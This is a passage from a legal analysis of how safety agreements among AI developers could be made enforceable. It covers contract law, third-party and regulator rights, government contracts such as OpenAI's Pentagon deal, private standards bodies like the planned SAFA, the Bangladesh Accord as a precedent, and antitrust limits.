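Section 122(18) probably gives little help to an agreement among AI developers, because A and C deal with B as competitors and not as its stockholders. The Chancery judge's distinction is more useful to them. A release condition for one kind of model is probably an ordinary commercial term, but if A and C could veto B's research budget or choice of chief executive, the agreement would look more like the one in *Moelis*, and competition authorities would object as well.

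B's directors may still ask for a fiduciary out. If that clause applied whenever the board thought a release was in the company's interests, B's promise would be worth very little. Even without such a clause, directors can decide to break the promise and have the company pay damages. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which makes a costly safety promise easier to defend.

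### Developer D, which never signed

Suppose a fourth company in the invented case, Developer D, attended the meeting at which A, B and C signed, but did not sign the document. The next day it releases a powerful model that no outsider has tested. D has broken no promise, even though its model is more dangerous than B's and the document describes testing as the duty of every responsible developer.

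Several companies at the White House event of September 2026 were in D's position. Besides the heads of Microsoft and AMD, Hindustan Times lists Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and two executives of the software company Palantir among those who attended without signing the Accord. Attending a ceremony is not acceptance, and silence usually isn't either. D could still become a party by its conduct if it gave the evaluator access on the agreed terms and accepted A's confidential test results in return. Dealings of that kind created a contract in *RTS*.

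The same limit applies to SAFA, the planned self-regulatory body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that it would have no government oversight. According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta was not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might apply to it later if its models became capable enough. As a private body, SAFA could not bind Meta just because a Meta model had crossed a threshold. Meta would have to join or accept the standards in some other contract, or a statute would have to impose them. Meta's consent looked unlikely that month. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg as rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards, four days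 before he signed the Accord.

Signatories have some indirect ways to reach an outsider. If A rents computing power to D, it can make independent testing a condition of the next rental contract. D would then have to arrange the testing because it had agreed to do so, though A's refusal to deal with a competitor on other terms could raise competition problems. An outsider can also be liable for knowingly persuading a signatory to break a contract. English courts have accepted this kind of claim since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager lured a singer away from a rival's theatre, and American courts recognise a similar one. If D knew of B's promise and paid B to hand over the model before testing was complete, A and C might be able to sue D, but they still could not make D test its own models.

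### The evaluator and the public

An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract that others made for its benefit. Section 302 of the Restatement distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who cannot. If a woman pays a builder to repair her son's roof, the son is an intended beneficiary, while a neighbour whose house gains value is an incidental one. To be an intended beneficiary, the outsider must show that giving it a right to performance would serve the parties' intentions. It must also show either that performance would pay a debt owed to it or that the person who obtained the promise meant it to benefit.

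Under California law, which the sample clause above chose, an outsider can sue to enforce a contract only if benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract and the lawsuit fits the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations. The state's Supreme Court set out this test in *Goonewardene v ADP* (2019). It isn't enough that the parties knew the outsider would benefit. The court therefore refused to let an employee sue the payroll company that her employer had hired.

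In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term of a contract if the contract says they may. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. In either case, the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Many commercial contracts exclude the Act in one sentence.

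The evaluator in the invented case easily passes the identification test because the document names it. Whether 30 days' access is a benefit to the evaluator is less clear. A and C probably wanted the evaluator to have access so that they and the public would learn about dangers, much as a house buyer wants a surveyor to see the cellar. A promise to pay the evaluator's fee would be different, since that money is plainly for the evaluator. Two sentences would remove the doubt:

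> The Evaluator may enforce clauses 1 and 2 against any Party as if it had signed this agreement. No other person who is not a Party may enforce any of its terms.

Members of the public have a weaker claim than the evaluator. Everyone benefits if B withholds a dangerous model, so if benefiting were enough, everyone could sue, and it is hard to believe that B agreed to that. The US Supreme Court rejected a stronger claim in *Astra v Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped the prices they could charge certain clinics. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these clinics, sued the manufacturers for overcharging and argued that the agreements existed for the clinics' benefit. The Court ruled unanimously against the county. The agreements were standard forms that repeated duties already in a statute. Congress had left enforcement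 of that statute to the government, so the county could not enforce the same duties by suing under the agreements.

Part of that reasoning doesn't apply to the Accord, because the Accord doesn't restate a statute and so a lawsuit would have no enforcement scheme to bypass. But a member of the public would first have to show that the Accord was a contract, and then that the six companies meant to give outsiders a right to enforce it. The Accord's stated hope of giving the public confidence in the technology is far from enough to show that intent.

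### A regulator that wants to investigate B

Suppose A, B and C had agreed to send every dispute about testing to a private arbitrator, and a regulator investigates B's early release. B argues that the matter must go to the arbitrator. The argument fails because the regulator never agreed to arbitrate.

*Waffle House* is the leading authority. Eric Baker's job application required him to arbitrate any employment dispute. He had a seizure at work and soon lost his job. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and the agency sued in its own name. A lower court allowed it to seek an order against future discrimination, but not back pay or damages for Baker, because he had agreed to arbitrate. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty"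 and that the statute gave the agency control of its own case. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the agency should not be able to do for an employee what the employee had agreed not to do for himself.

The majority accepted that private dealings can affect what an agency recovers. If Baker had taken a cash settlement, any award to the agency on his behalf would have shrunk accordingly. The Court left open whether a settlement or an arbitrator's decision could affect the agency's claim in other ways. So if B compensated A and C, that might reduce what a regulator could obtain for them, but it would not give B immunity.

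A regulator that is free to act may still choose not to. The Court noted that the EEOC received 79,896 charges of discrimination in fiscal year 2000 and filed 291 lawsuits. *Waffle House* also depended on powers that Congress had already given the agency, and A, B and C cannot give a regulator powers it lacks by naming it in their document. If B's regulator were the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it could use its existing authority over deceptive practices.

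B may instead claim that an official told it nine days of testing would be enough. Relying on such a statement might support an estoppel between private parties, but it rarely does against the US government. In *OPM v Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He got outdated advice, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the mistake could not entitle him to public money that Congress had not authorised. The Court left open whether estoppel could succeed against the government in other cases, but noted that it had never upheld such a claim. A developer that wants to rely on an official's view should get it in writing from someone with the authority to give it.

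Parties also have limited control over which court hears their dispute. A court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the defendant, and subject-matter jurisdiction, which is power over that type of case. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that a defendant can consent to personal jurisdiction because the requirement exists to protect the defendant. But consent cannot create subject-matter jurisdiction in a federal court, because the Constitution and Congress set those limits.

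A clause that sends all disputes to a federal court can fail if the parties share a home state. For example, A and B might both be Delaware corporations whose document sends all disputes to the federal court in San Francisco. A contract claim usually arises under state law, and a federal court can normally hear such a claim only if no claimant shares a home state with a defendant. Because Delaware is a home state of both companies, the court would have to dismiss the case even if both wanted it to stay. California's state courts or an arbitrator could hear it.

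### When the government signs too

The legal position is less clear when a public authority is itself a party. President Trump signed the Accord alongside the six executives, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, but the Accord assigns all four layers of controls to the companies. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes the text for leaving unclear when the government may intervene and what tools it may use. A company that signed hoping to avoid regulation therefore received no promise that the government would refrain from regulating it.

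Other arrangements look more like two-sided agreements. According to a briefing by the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements in May 2026 under which several developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, access to models before release. A developer negotiating such an agreement has more reason to check the official's powers than it would a company executive's, because apparent authority can bind a company but not the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance v Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agent had assured Idaho farmers that their wheat was covered. The regulations excluded it, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover.

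Even an official with full authority may be unable to promise how the government will use its powers later. In the English case *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), the British legation in Stockholm had assured a Swedish shipowner during the First World War that its ship could leave Britain again if it brought an approved cargo. The authorities let the ship leave after its first trip but not after its second. Mr Justice Rowlatt dismissed the owner's claim. He said the government could bind itself by a commercial contract, but an assurance of this kind could not restrict its future executive action, which had to depend on the community's needs at the time. The rule comes from a single judge at first instance, and lawyers have long argued about how far it extends. It would still be a problem for a developer whose only protection was a minister's assurance that testing would remain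 voluntary.

American law allows the government to promise more, at least if it is willing to pay damages when it breaks the promise. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Congress abolished this treatment in 1989, and several of the banks collapsed or came close to it. The new law still applied to the banks, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v Winstar* (1996), by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

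In a similar contract, the government could promise an AI developer that it would accept a set testing procedure for five years. If Congress imposed stricter tests in the third year, the developer would have to comply. It might recover its losses if the contract clearly placed the risk of new legislation on the government.

### Whether OpenAI's Pentagon contract fixes the law in place

A 2026 dispute was about whether a contract with the government can preserve today's rules. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had asked Anthropic to revise its existing contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic did not agree. OpenAI then reached its own deal and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

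The published clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bars using it to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023) and requires rigorous testing of AI in such weapons before deployment.

OpenAI reads the contract as referring to these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so its technology must stay within them even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, said that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The date on the directive is the best textual support for this view, because it would have been odd to specify one version if any later version would do.

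Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that "lawful" refers to the law in force when the Department uses the system. They read the sentence about the directive as describing current policy without adding a contractual duty. International investment contracts sometimes contain "freezing clauses", which expressly fix the law as of the signing date, but the published wording has no such clause. They quote Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who says the Department can change its own policies whenever it wants.

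Their case law supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free passes for life to settle their injury claims. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. *Mottley* shows that a contract cannot require what a later statute forbids. OpenAI, however, is concerned that the rules will become looser. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement of human control, it could normally still lawfully keep using human control to honor a promise to a supplier. A customer can agree to limits on its use of a product even if no law requires them, and Congress can still legislate.

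Howard and Versweyveld make a stronger argument about the wording. The restriction on autonomous weapons applies where "Department policy requires human control" and gives no date for that policy, so the natural reading is that the restriction narrows if the policy does. Mulligan's statement doesn't change this, because a court would look for an intention that the Department shared or that OpenAI had communicated to it. Emails from the negotiations or a clause that OpenAI has not published could show such an intention. Tying the restriction to the 2023 directive would not be enough either because, as Howard and Versweyveld note, the directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass the required tests.

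On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced additional, stronger wording on surveillance. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Department states that it understands this to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The wording prohibits this surveillance whether or not another policy also does. Its weakness is the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government could use to argue that the prohibition goes no further than the law does.

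OpenAI also relies on protections that don't depend on how a judge would read the clause. It runs the models on its own cloud systems, keeps control of their safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department breached it.

A drafter who wanted the 2023 standard to last could attach the directive to the contract and write:

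> The Department shall not use the AI System in any way that the attached directive, in its version of 25 January 2023, would prohibit, even if the Department later amends or withdraws that directive.

The government might answer that it is not liable when its own "public and general" acts affect its contracts. Federal courts treat this rule as part of every government contract. The defence would be strong if Congress passed a general law that made the restriction impossible to keep. It would be much weaker if the Department had changed its internal policy and then used OpenAI's system in a way it had promised not to.

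## Giving a private body power over its members

A and C have a contract with B, but neither can enter B's offices to test what its model can do. Suppose the three companies set up a non-profit organisation, the Council, to inspect their models and rule on complaints. The Council has only the powers over B that B has agreed to give it.

### How a signature becomes a court order

A private body gains enforceable power over its members when they agree to follow its rules, submit to inspection and discipline, and arbitrate disputes. If a member then ignores the arbitrator's decision, a court enforces it.

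Members may need only a one-page form to accept the rules, which lawyers call accession, and they don't have to sign anything with one another. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (House of Lords, 1897), two yacht owners had each entered a regatta by signing a letter to the club's secretary agreeing to its sailing rules. One yacht, the *Satanita*, ran into the other and sank it. The rules made the *Satanita*'s owner liable for all the damage, whereas a statute would have capped liability according to the ship's tonnage. The Lords held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering on these terms, so the cap did not apply. If A, B and C each accept the Council's rules, A can probably rely on them against B in the same way.

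A developer that accepts a private body's rules "as amended from time to time" is agreeing to rules that nobody has written yet. The developer would be sensible to ask for notice of any change and a vote on it.

The second step is for members to agree to inspection and discipline. A public inspector who is refused entry can often get a warrant, but a private inspector can only report a breach. The rules therefore need to list the records, staff and systems that a member must make available, and the penalties for refusing. Courts hold private bodies to the wording of their own rules. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a trade association of fairground operators had fined Frank Lee £100 for "unfair competition" over a pitch at a Bradford fair, and expelled him when he didn't pay. The English Court of Appeal held that Lee's conduct was not unfair competition under the guild's rule, so the fine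 and the expulsion were void. A rule against "irresponsible releases" would invite the same kind of challenge.

The third step is an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to one or more private judges. Their decision is called an award. The Council's own rulings would probably not count as awards, because B's dispute may well be with the Council, and nobody can be an independent arbitrator in their own case. So the clause has to provide for someone else to decide. It should also name the seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts supervise it.

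Arbitrators can't force a party to comply with an award, so enforcing it takes a court. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce arbitral awards made in other countries. The judge doesn't rehear the case and can refuse enforcement only on a short list of grounds. The main ones are that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that the losing party had no fair chance to present its case, that the award dealt with matters outside the agreement, and that enforcing it would violate the country's public policy.

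The Convention may not apply to A, B and C. Under the American statute that implements it, an agreement solely between US citizens, including US companies, falls outside the Convention unless their relationship has a reasonable connection with another country. Three Californian developers would normally rely on the Federal Arbitration Act instead. Section 9 of that Act requires a court to confirm an award if the parties agreed that a court could enter judgment on it, so many American arbitration clauses end by saying this. If a judge confirms an award ordering B to reopen access and B still refuses, B can be held in contempt of court. The state is then compelling B, but B's consent made that possible.

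### Where the power ends

Developer D never signed, so the Council can't inspect its models or summon it to arbitration. Even over members, the Council has only the powers the clause gives it. In *Stolt-Nielsen v AnimalFeeds* (2010), arbitrators allowed a customer to bring a claim on behalf of a class of shipping customers, although the parties accepted that they had never agreed on class arbitration. The US Supreme Court overturned the decision because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement.

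This matters for AI because training a model and using it internally can create risks before its release. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A, B and C promised only to give access before release and to withhold a dangerous model, so if B spends six months using an untested model to write its own software, an arbitrator appointed under their agreement has no power to object.

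Members can also leave. In *NLRB v Granite State* (1972), a union had fined workers who resigned during a strike and went back to work. The US Supreme Court held that the union had no more control over former members than over any stranger. The decision rested on federal labour law, but its reasoning applies easily to other bodies whose power depends on membership. A rule can reduce the problem by keeping former members answerable for what they did before they left. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, can generally bring a complaint about earlier conduct for two years after someone leaves a member firm. The exit terms should settle how much notice a departing developer must give.

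Amodei himself doesn't think consent is enough. In UA.News' account, he argues that only legislation can ensure that companies comply across the industry.

### The Jockey Club and the Takeover Panel

Two decisions of the English Court of Appeal concern what someone can do when a private body has treated them badly.

In the first, *Aga Khan* (1992), the Jockey Club, which then regulated British horse racing, had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa, winner of the Oaks, because her urine sample contained traces of a banned substance. He asked for judicial review, the procedure by which English courts check that public bodies have acted lawfully and fairly. The judges accepted that the club regulated a significant national activity and that anyone who wanted to race horses in Britain effectively had to accept its rules. They still refused review, because the club's power over the Aga Khan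 came from his agreement to those rules and the government had not made the club part of any system of its own. If the club had treated him wrongly, he could sue it for breach of contract.

*Datafin* (1986) concerned the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, which the City of London had set up to police company takeovers. At the time the Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it supervised. Datafin, a bidder for a printing company, complained that a rival bidder had broken the takeover code, and the Panel rejected the complaint. Datafin lost in court on the facts, but the court held that it could review the Panel's decision because the Panel performed a public function. The government had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of legislating, and public authorities and the Stock Exchange could punish people who ignored its rulings.

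The Panel had great power over companies that had never consented to it, because others were willing to act on its decisions. An AI standards body could gain influence in the same way. If cloud providers refused to host models without the body's certificate, or the government refused to buy them, D would have to take the body seriously even if it never joined.

If English law applied, most AI standards bodies would start out closer to the Jockey Club. A member could sue on the rules, while a charity that thought the body too lenient would probably have no claim. An excluded developer would be in a slightly better position than the charity. In *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), the Court of Appeal allowed Florence Nagle, whom the Jockey Club had refused a trainer's licence because she was a woman, to proceed with her claim although she had no contract with the club. (Shutting out rivals raises competition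 problems too.)

If a government dropped its own plans and told companies to follow the body's rulings, the body would be more like the Takeover Panel in *Datafin*. Outsiders with a sufficient interest could then ask a judge to examine a decision. They might not get it reversed, because Sir John Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, expected courts normally to let the Panel's decisions stand and give guidance for later cases. He worried about disrupting the markets in the middle of a bid. A judge might be equally reluctant to interfere in the week of a model's release, although a release can be harder to reverse than a takeover.

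American courts ask instead whether the private body was acting for the state. In *NCAA v Tarkanian* (1988), the association that runs college sport had pressed a public university to suspend its basketball coach. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the association was not a state actor, so it did not owe the coach the fair procedure that the Constitution requires of government. An American standards body would probably be in the same position unless the government controlled it or gave it public powers, so members who wanted fair procedure would have to write it into the body's rules.

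### The Bangladesh Accord

The most developed binding private inspection agreement is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed it within weeks of the April 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 brands later joined, and the programme covered over 1,600 factories.

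The brands made promises to the unions that a court could understand. Each brand had to:

- help pay for the programme, up to $500,000 a year;
- require its suppliers to accept independent inspections and make the repairs that the inspectors ordered;
- stop buying from a supplier that refused;
- negotiate prices and other terms that left the supplier able to afford the repairs.

The Bangladesh Accord had power over factories that were not parties to it, because their customers were members. More than a hundred factories lost the right to supply those members.

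A complaint against a brand went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair provided by the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could then go to binding arbitration. The agreement provided for enforcement of the award in the courts of the losing party's home country, under the New York Convention where it applied.

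In 2016 the unions used this clause against two global brands. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not offered terms that made the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered both cases and kept the brands' names confidential. The brands objected that the claims were not ready for arbitration because the steering committee had never decided them on their merits. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected this objection.

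Both brands then settled. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are confidential. In the second, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. Of this, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and the rest went to a fund that supports the unions' work for supply-chain workers.

The settlements are good evidence that an arbitration clause can make a large company pay. They don't show how arbitrators would have interpreted the duties or whether a court would have enforced an award, because the cases settled before either question arose. The second case also took well over a year, which is tolerable in a dispute about installing fire doors but useless to an evaluator who has 30 days with a model. The drafters had slowed the process by not naming a seat of arbitration or an institution to run it.

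The programme reported that factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the safety defects found in its first inspections by the end of the original five-year term in 2018, and more than 90 per cent by 2020. These self-reported figures don't measure how many lives the repairs saved. Many repairs were also far behind schedule.

It is harder to tell how much of this happened because the Bangladesh Accord was legally enforceable. A group of mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, refused to join and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions had no power to take a brand to arbitration. The Alliance also reported that its factories had completed more than 90 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two programmes shared many factories, so the Alliance may have benefited from pressure by the Accord's members. The economist Laura Boudreau ran a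 randomised trial in 84 of the Alliance's factories, published in 2024, and found that pressure from the brands to set up proper safety committees improved compliance and had small positive effects on safety. Buyers can evidently get some results without a union that can sue them, but the Accord also provided a remedy against the buyers themselves.

Bangladesh could still end the arrangement. After litigation in the country's courts over whether it could continue, the programme handed its local operations in 2020 to a new body with seats for factory owners, brands and unions.

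### Rivals with no union across the table

AI developers could copy most of the clauses in the Bangladesh Accord, but they would struggle to find signatories like its unions. The unions had members in the factories and wanted the repairs done. They had no clothing business to protect, and if they brought a claim against a brand, they had no reason to fear that the brand would bring the same kind of claim against them.

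If developer A takes developer B to arbitration over a test that was too short, A can expect B to examine its own next release just as closely, so both may prefer to overlook each other's breaches. A might also complain just to delay a competitor whose model is better. Both an arbitrator and the public would find it hard to tell a safety complaint from a commercial one.

The number of members also matters. With more than 200 brands in the programme, no single company could paralyse it by leaving, whereas the Council would lose a third of its members if B resigned. If employees of A, B and C ran the Council, two competitors would also outvote the third in every dispute.

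The brands also opened other people's buildings to inspection, whereas an AI developer would be opening its own most valuable secrets to an organisation partly funded by its rivals. Finally, tests for dangerous capabilities are much less settled than the methods engineers already had for checking whether a column could carry a floor, so the Council would often have to write a standard and apply it in the same year.

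A drafter can partly fix this by giving someone who isn't a competitor the right to complain. The evaluator is the obvious candidate because it will be the first to know when its access ends, though it may hesitate to sue a company it hopes will hire it again. Staff representatives or a charity with its own funding would be more independent. They would need to sign the agreement or have an express right to enforce it.

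### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The closest real counterpart to the Council is SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he took FINRA as his model. FINRA is private and funded by its industry, but a federal agency oversees it and the law requires brokers to join. An AI body with the same structure would not have the same power without similar legal backing.

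Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Fortune (2026) considered the proposal politically astute, because the Trump administration had said repeatedly that it did not want to license AI.

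Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with two others. Under Amodei's, a federal agency could block releases from the agency's first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum led by the United States.

Axios reports that developers would share a model "up to 30 days" before release, while Fortune reports "at least 30 days". The difference would decide the invented case, because B gave the evaluator nine days, which would comply with Axios's version but not Fortune's.

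Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint body before Amodei's September essay on slowing the pace of AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. According to 李, the White House then told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

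李 lists four functions for SAFA. Each would need its own promise from the members:

| Reported function | What a member would have to sign |
|---|---|
| Support third-party testing before deployment | A duty to give testers access, with a minimum period |
| Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | A duty to report, with a definition of an incident and a deadline |
| Specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments | An agreement that SAFA's reading of those commitments binds the member |
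| Accredit auditors and auditing organisations | A promise to use only accredited auditors |

The third function is the most interesting legally because it could turn a vague pledge, such as one of the 2024 Seoul commitments, into a precise contractual duty for SAFA's members.

In September, the planners had not decided who could be a member, and Stan notes that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to enforce its standards. They also had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but according to ETV Bharat, people in the industry doubted that it had enough expertise and money for increasingly complex models. According to 李, some planners wanted to add further tests to CAISI's but had not worked out how to divide the work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced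 AI* shows that the company had been asking for a stronger CAISI, so at least one founder did not want to replace it.

SAFA had apparently not opened by early December 2026. The September reports describe a plan that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The reports differ on how far the plan had got. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. 李 describes him as one of several names under discussion and adds that the group had not formally contacted some of the candidates. Stan cautions that The Next Web had not verified the original story. In early December, UA.News reported that OpenAI still wanted the industry to agree on common safety guidelines. Until SAFA has a rulebook that companies have accepted, it has no jurisdiction over anyone, including its founders.

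Critics object that the founders would write the rules in their own favour. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute the need for guardrails, only who should write them. Two months later, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Cohere signed the Paris Call, whose corporate signatories agreed to allow some independent testing. His objection was therefore not simply a way of avoiding outside evaluators. 李 writes that others told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

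Hassabis said most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. That explains why the developers would pay, but it doesn't justify letting them control the standards. The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied more broadly to critics who accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation that it can control. In UA.News' summary, he argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI regulation is public and most people distrust the companies. His argument applies better to a bill in Congress than to SAFA, whose founders negotiated in private. The founders' best response would be to give outsiders a majority on the board, publish the test for which models count as "frontier", and let an excluded developer appeal to an independent arbitrator.

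### A submission clause for A, B and C

The two-page document that A, B and C signed contains none of the four steps. They could add them as follows, with the Council also signing:

> 1. Each Party agrees with the Council and with every other Party to follow the Rules in Schedule 3. A change to the Rules takes effect 60 days after the Council has notified every Party in writing, and only if two-thirds of the Parties have approved it.
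>
> 2. Within two days of a written request, a Party shall give the Council's inspectors the records, staff interviews and model access listed in Schedule 4.
>
> 3. If the Council finds that a Party has cut short the Evaluator's access, it may order that Party to restore access and to suspend the model's release until the Evaluator has had 30 days of access in total. The Party shall obey the order unless an arbitrator suspends it.
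>
> 4. Three arbitrators, sitting in San Francisco under the Commercial Arbitration Rules of the American Arbitration Association, shall finally decide any dispute arising out of or in connection with this agreement, including any dispute about the Council's powers. The Council, the Evaluator or any Party may start the arbitration. Any court with jurisdiction may enter judgment on the award.
>
> 5. A Party that resigns remains bound by clauses 1 to 4 for every model it began training before its resignation took effect.

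The last sentence of clause 3 matters most in practice because it means B has to stop selling the model first and then persuade an arbitrator that the Council was wrong. Otherwise B could keep selling it during the dispute, and a dispute as long as the Bangladesh cases would outlast the model's commercial life. The association's rules allow for an emergency arbitrator, so B would not have to wait months for a hearing.

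Clause 4 lets the evaluator bring a claim itself, without relying on A or C. The evaluator should sign too, so that B cannot dispute its right to arbitrate. Clause 5 prevents B from escaping an inspection by resigning when the inspectors ask for access.

The Rules in Schedule 3 should also specify who runs the Council. If most of its board members have no ties to A, B or C, an order against B looks less like two competitors holding back a third.

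With these clauses in force, the evaluator could have alerted the Council on the ninth day, when B ended its access. The Council could have ordered B to restore access and take the model off its servers for the missing 21 days. If B had refused, an arbitrator could have repeated the order and a judge could have enforced it. But if B had published the model's weights on the ninth day, people who had not signed the agreement would already have copies.

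## Keeping the agreement within competition law

B has another defence that careful drafting about signatures and schedules cannot remove. B can admit that it signed the agreement and released the model on the ninth day, but argue that three competitors had no right to agree on when to release their products. If a court accepts this, A and C can't enforce the release promise, and their customers may sue them for making it.

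The leading American case is *Kaiser Steel v Mullins* (1982). Kaiser had promised in a union agreement to contribute to miners' health and pension funds, including contributions on coal it bought from producers that had no contract with the union. It didn't make the contributions on that coal, and the funds' trustees sued. Kaiser argued that the promise broke antitrust law (the American name for competition law) and labour law. The Supreme Court held that Kaiser could use this defence even though it had signed the agreement, because courts do not enforce illegal promises.

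European Union law reaches the same result through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or "technical development". Article 101(2) makes such agreements void. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies cannot avoid these rules by using arbitration. In *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999), the European Court of Justice treated Article 101 as a matter of public policy, so a national court can set aside an arbitration award that conflicts with it.

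If one clause of an agreement is unlawful, the rest can still be enforceable. In *Kelly v Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay because he and the seller had also agreed to keep onions off the futures market. The US Supreme Court made him pay because buying onions at a fair price was lawful in itself. European courts also strike out only the unlawful clauses if the others can work without them.

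An honour clause gives no protection from competition law, because an agreement can be unlawful without being a binding contract. Under US antitrust law, an agreement is any shared understanding between competitors, whether or not a court would enforce it. In 1969, the European Commission fined quinine producers over an arrangement that included a "gentlemen's agreement".

### Two tests for agreements between competitors

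Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) sets out the two main tests they use.

Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se. The claimant need only prove that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider justifications for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The claimant must show harm to competition, the defendants can respond by showing benefits to competition, and the claimant can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. This takes years and extensive expert evidence, but defendants often win.

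A promise to hold back a model looks like a restriction of output. But Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation to have a product at all. A sports league, for example, can't exist unless its teams agree on the rules of the game. AI developers have sold models for years without agreeing on release conditions, so their better argument is that courts have little experience with such agreements.

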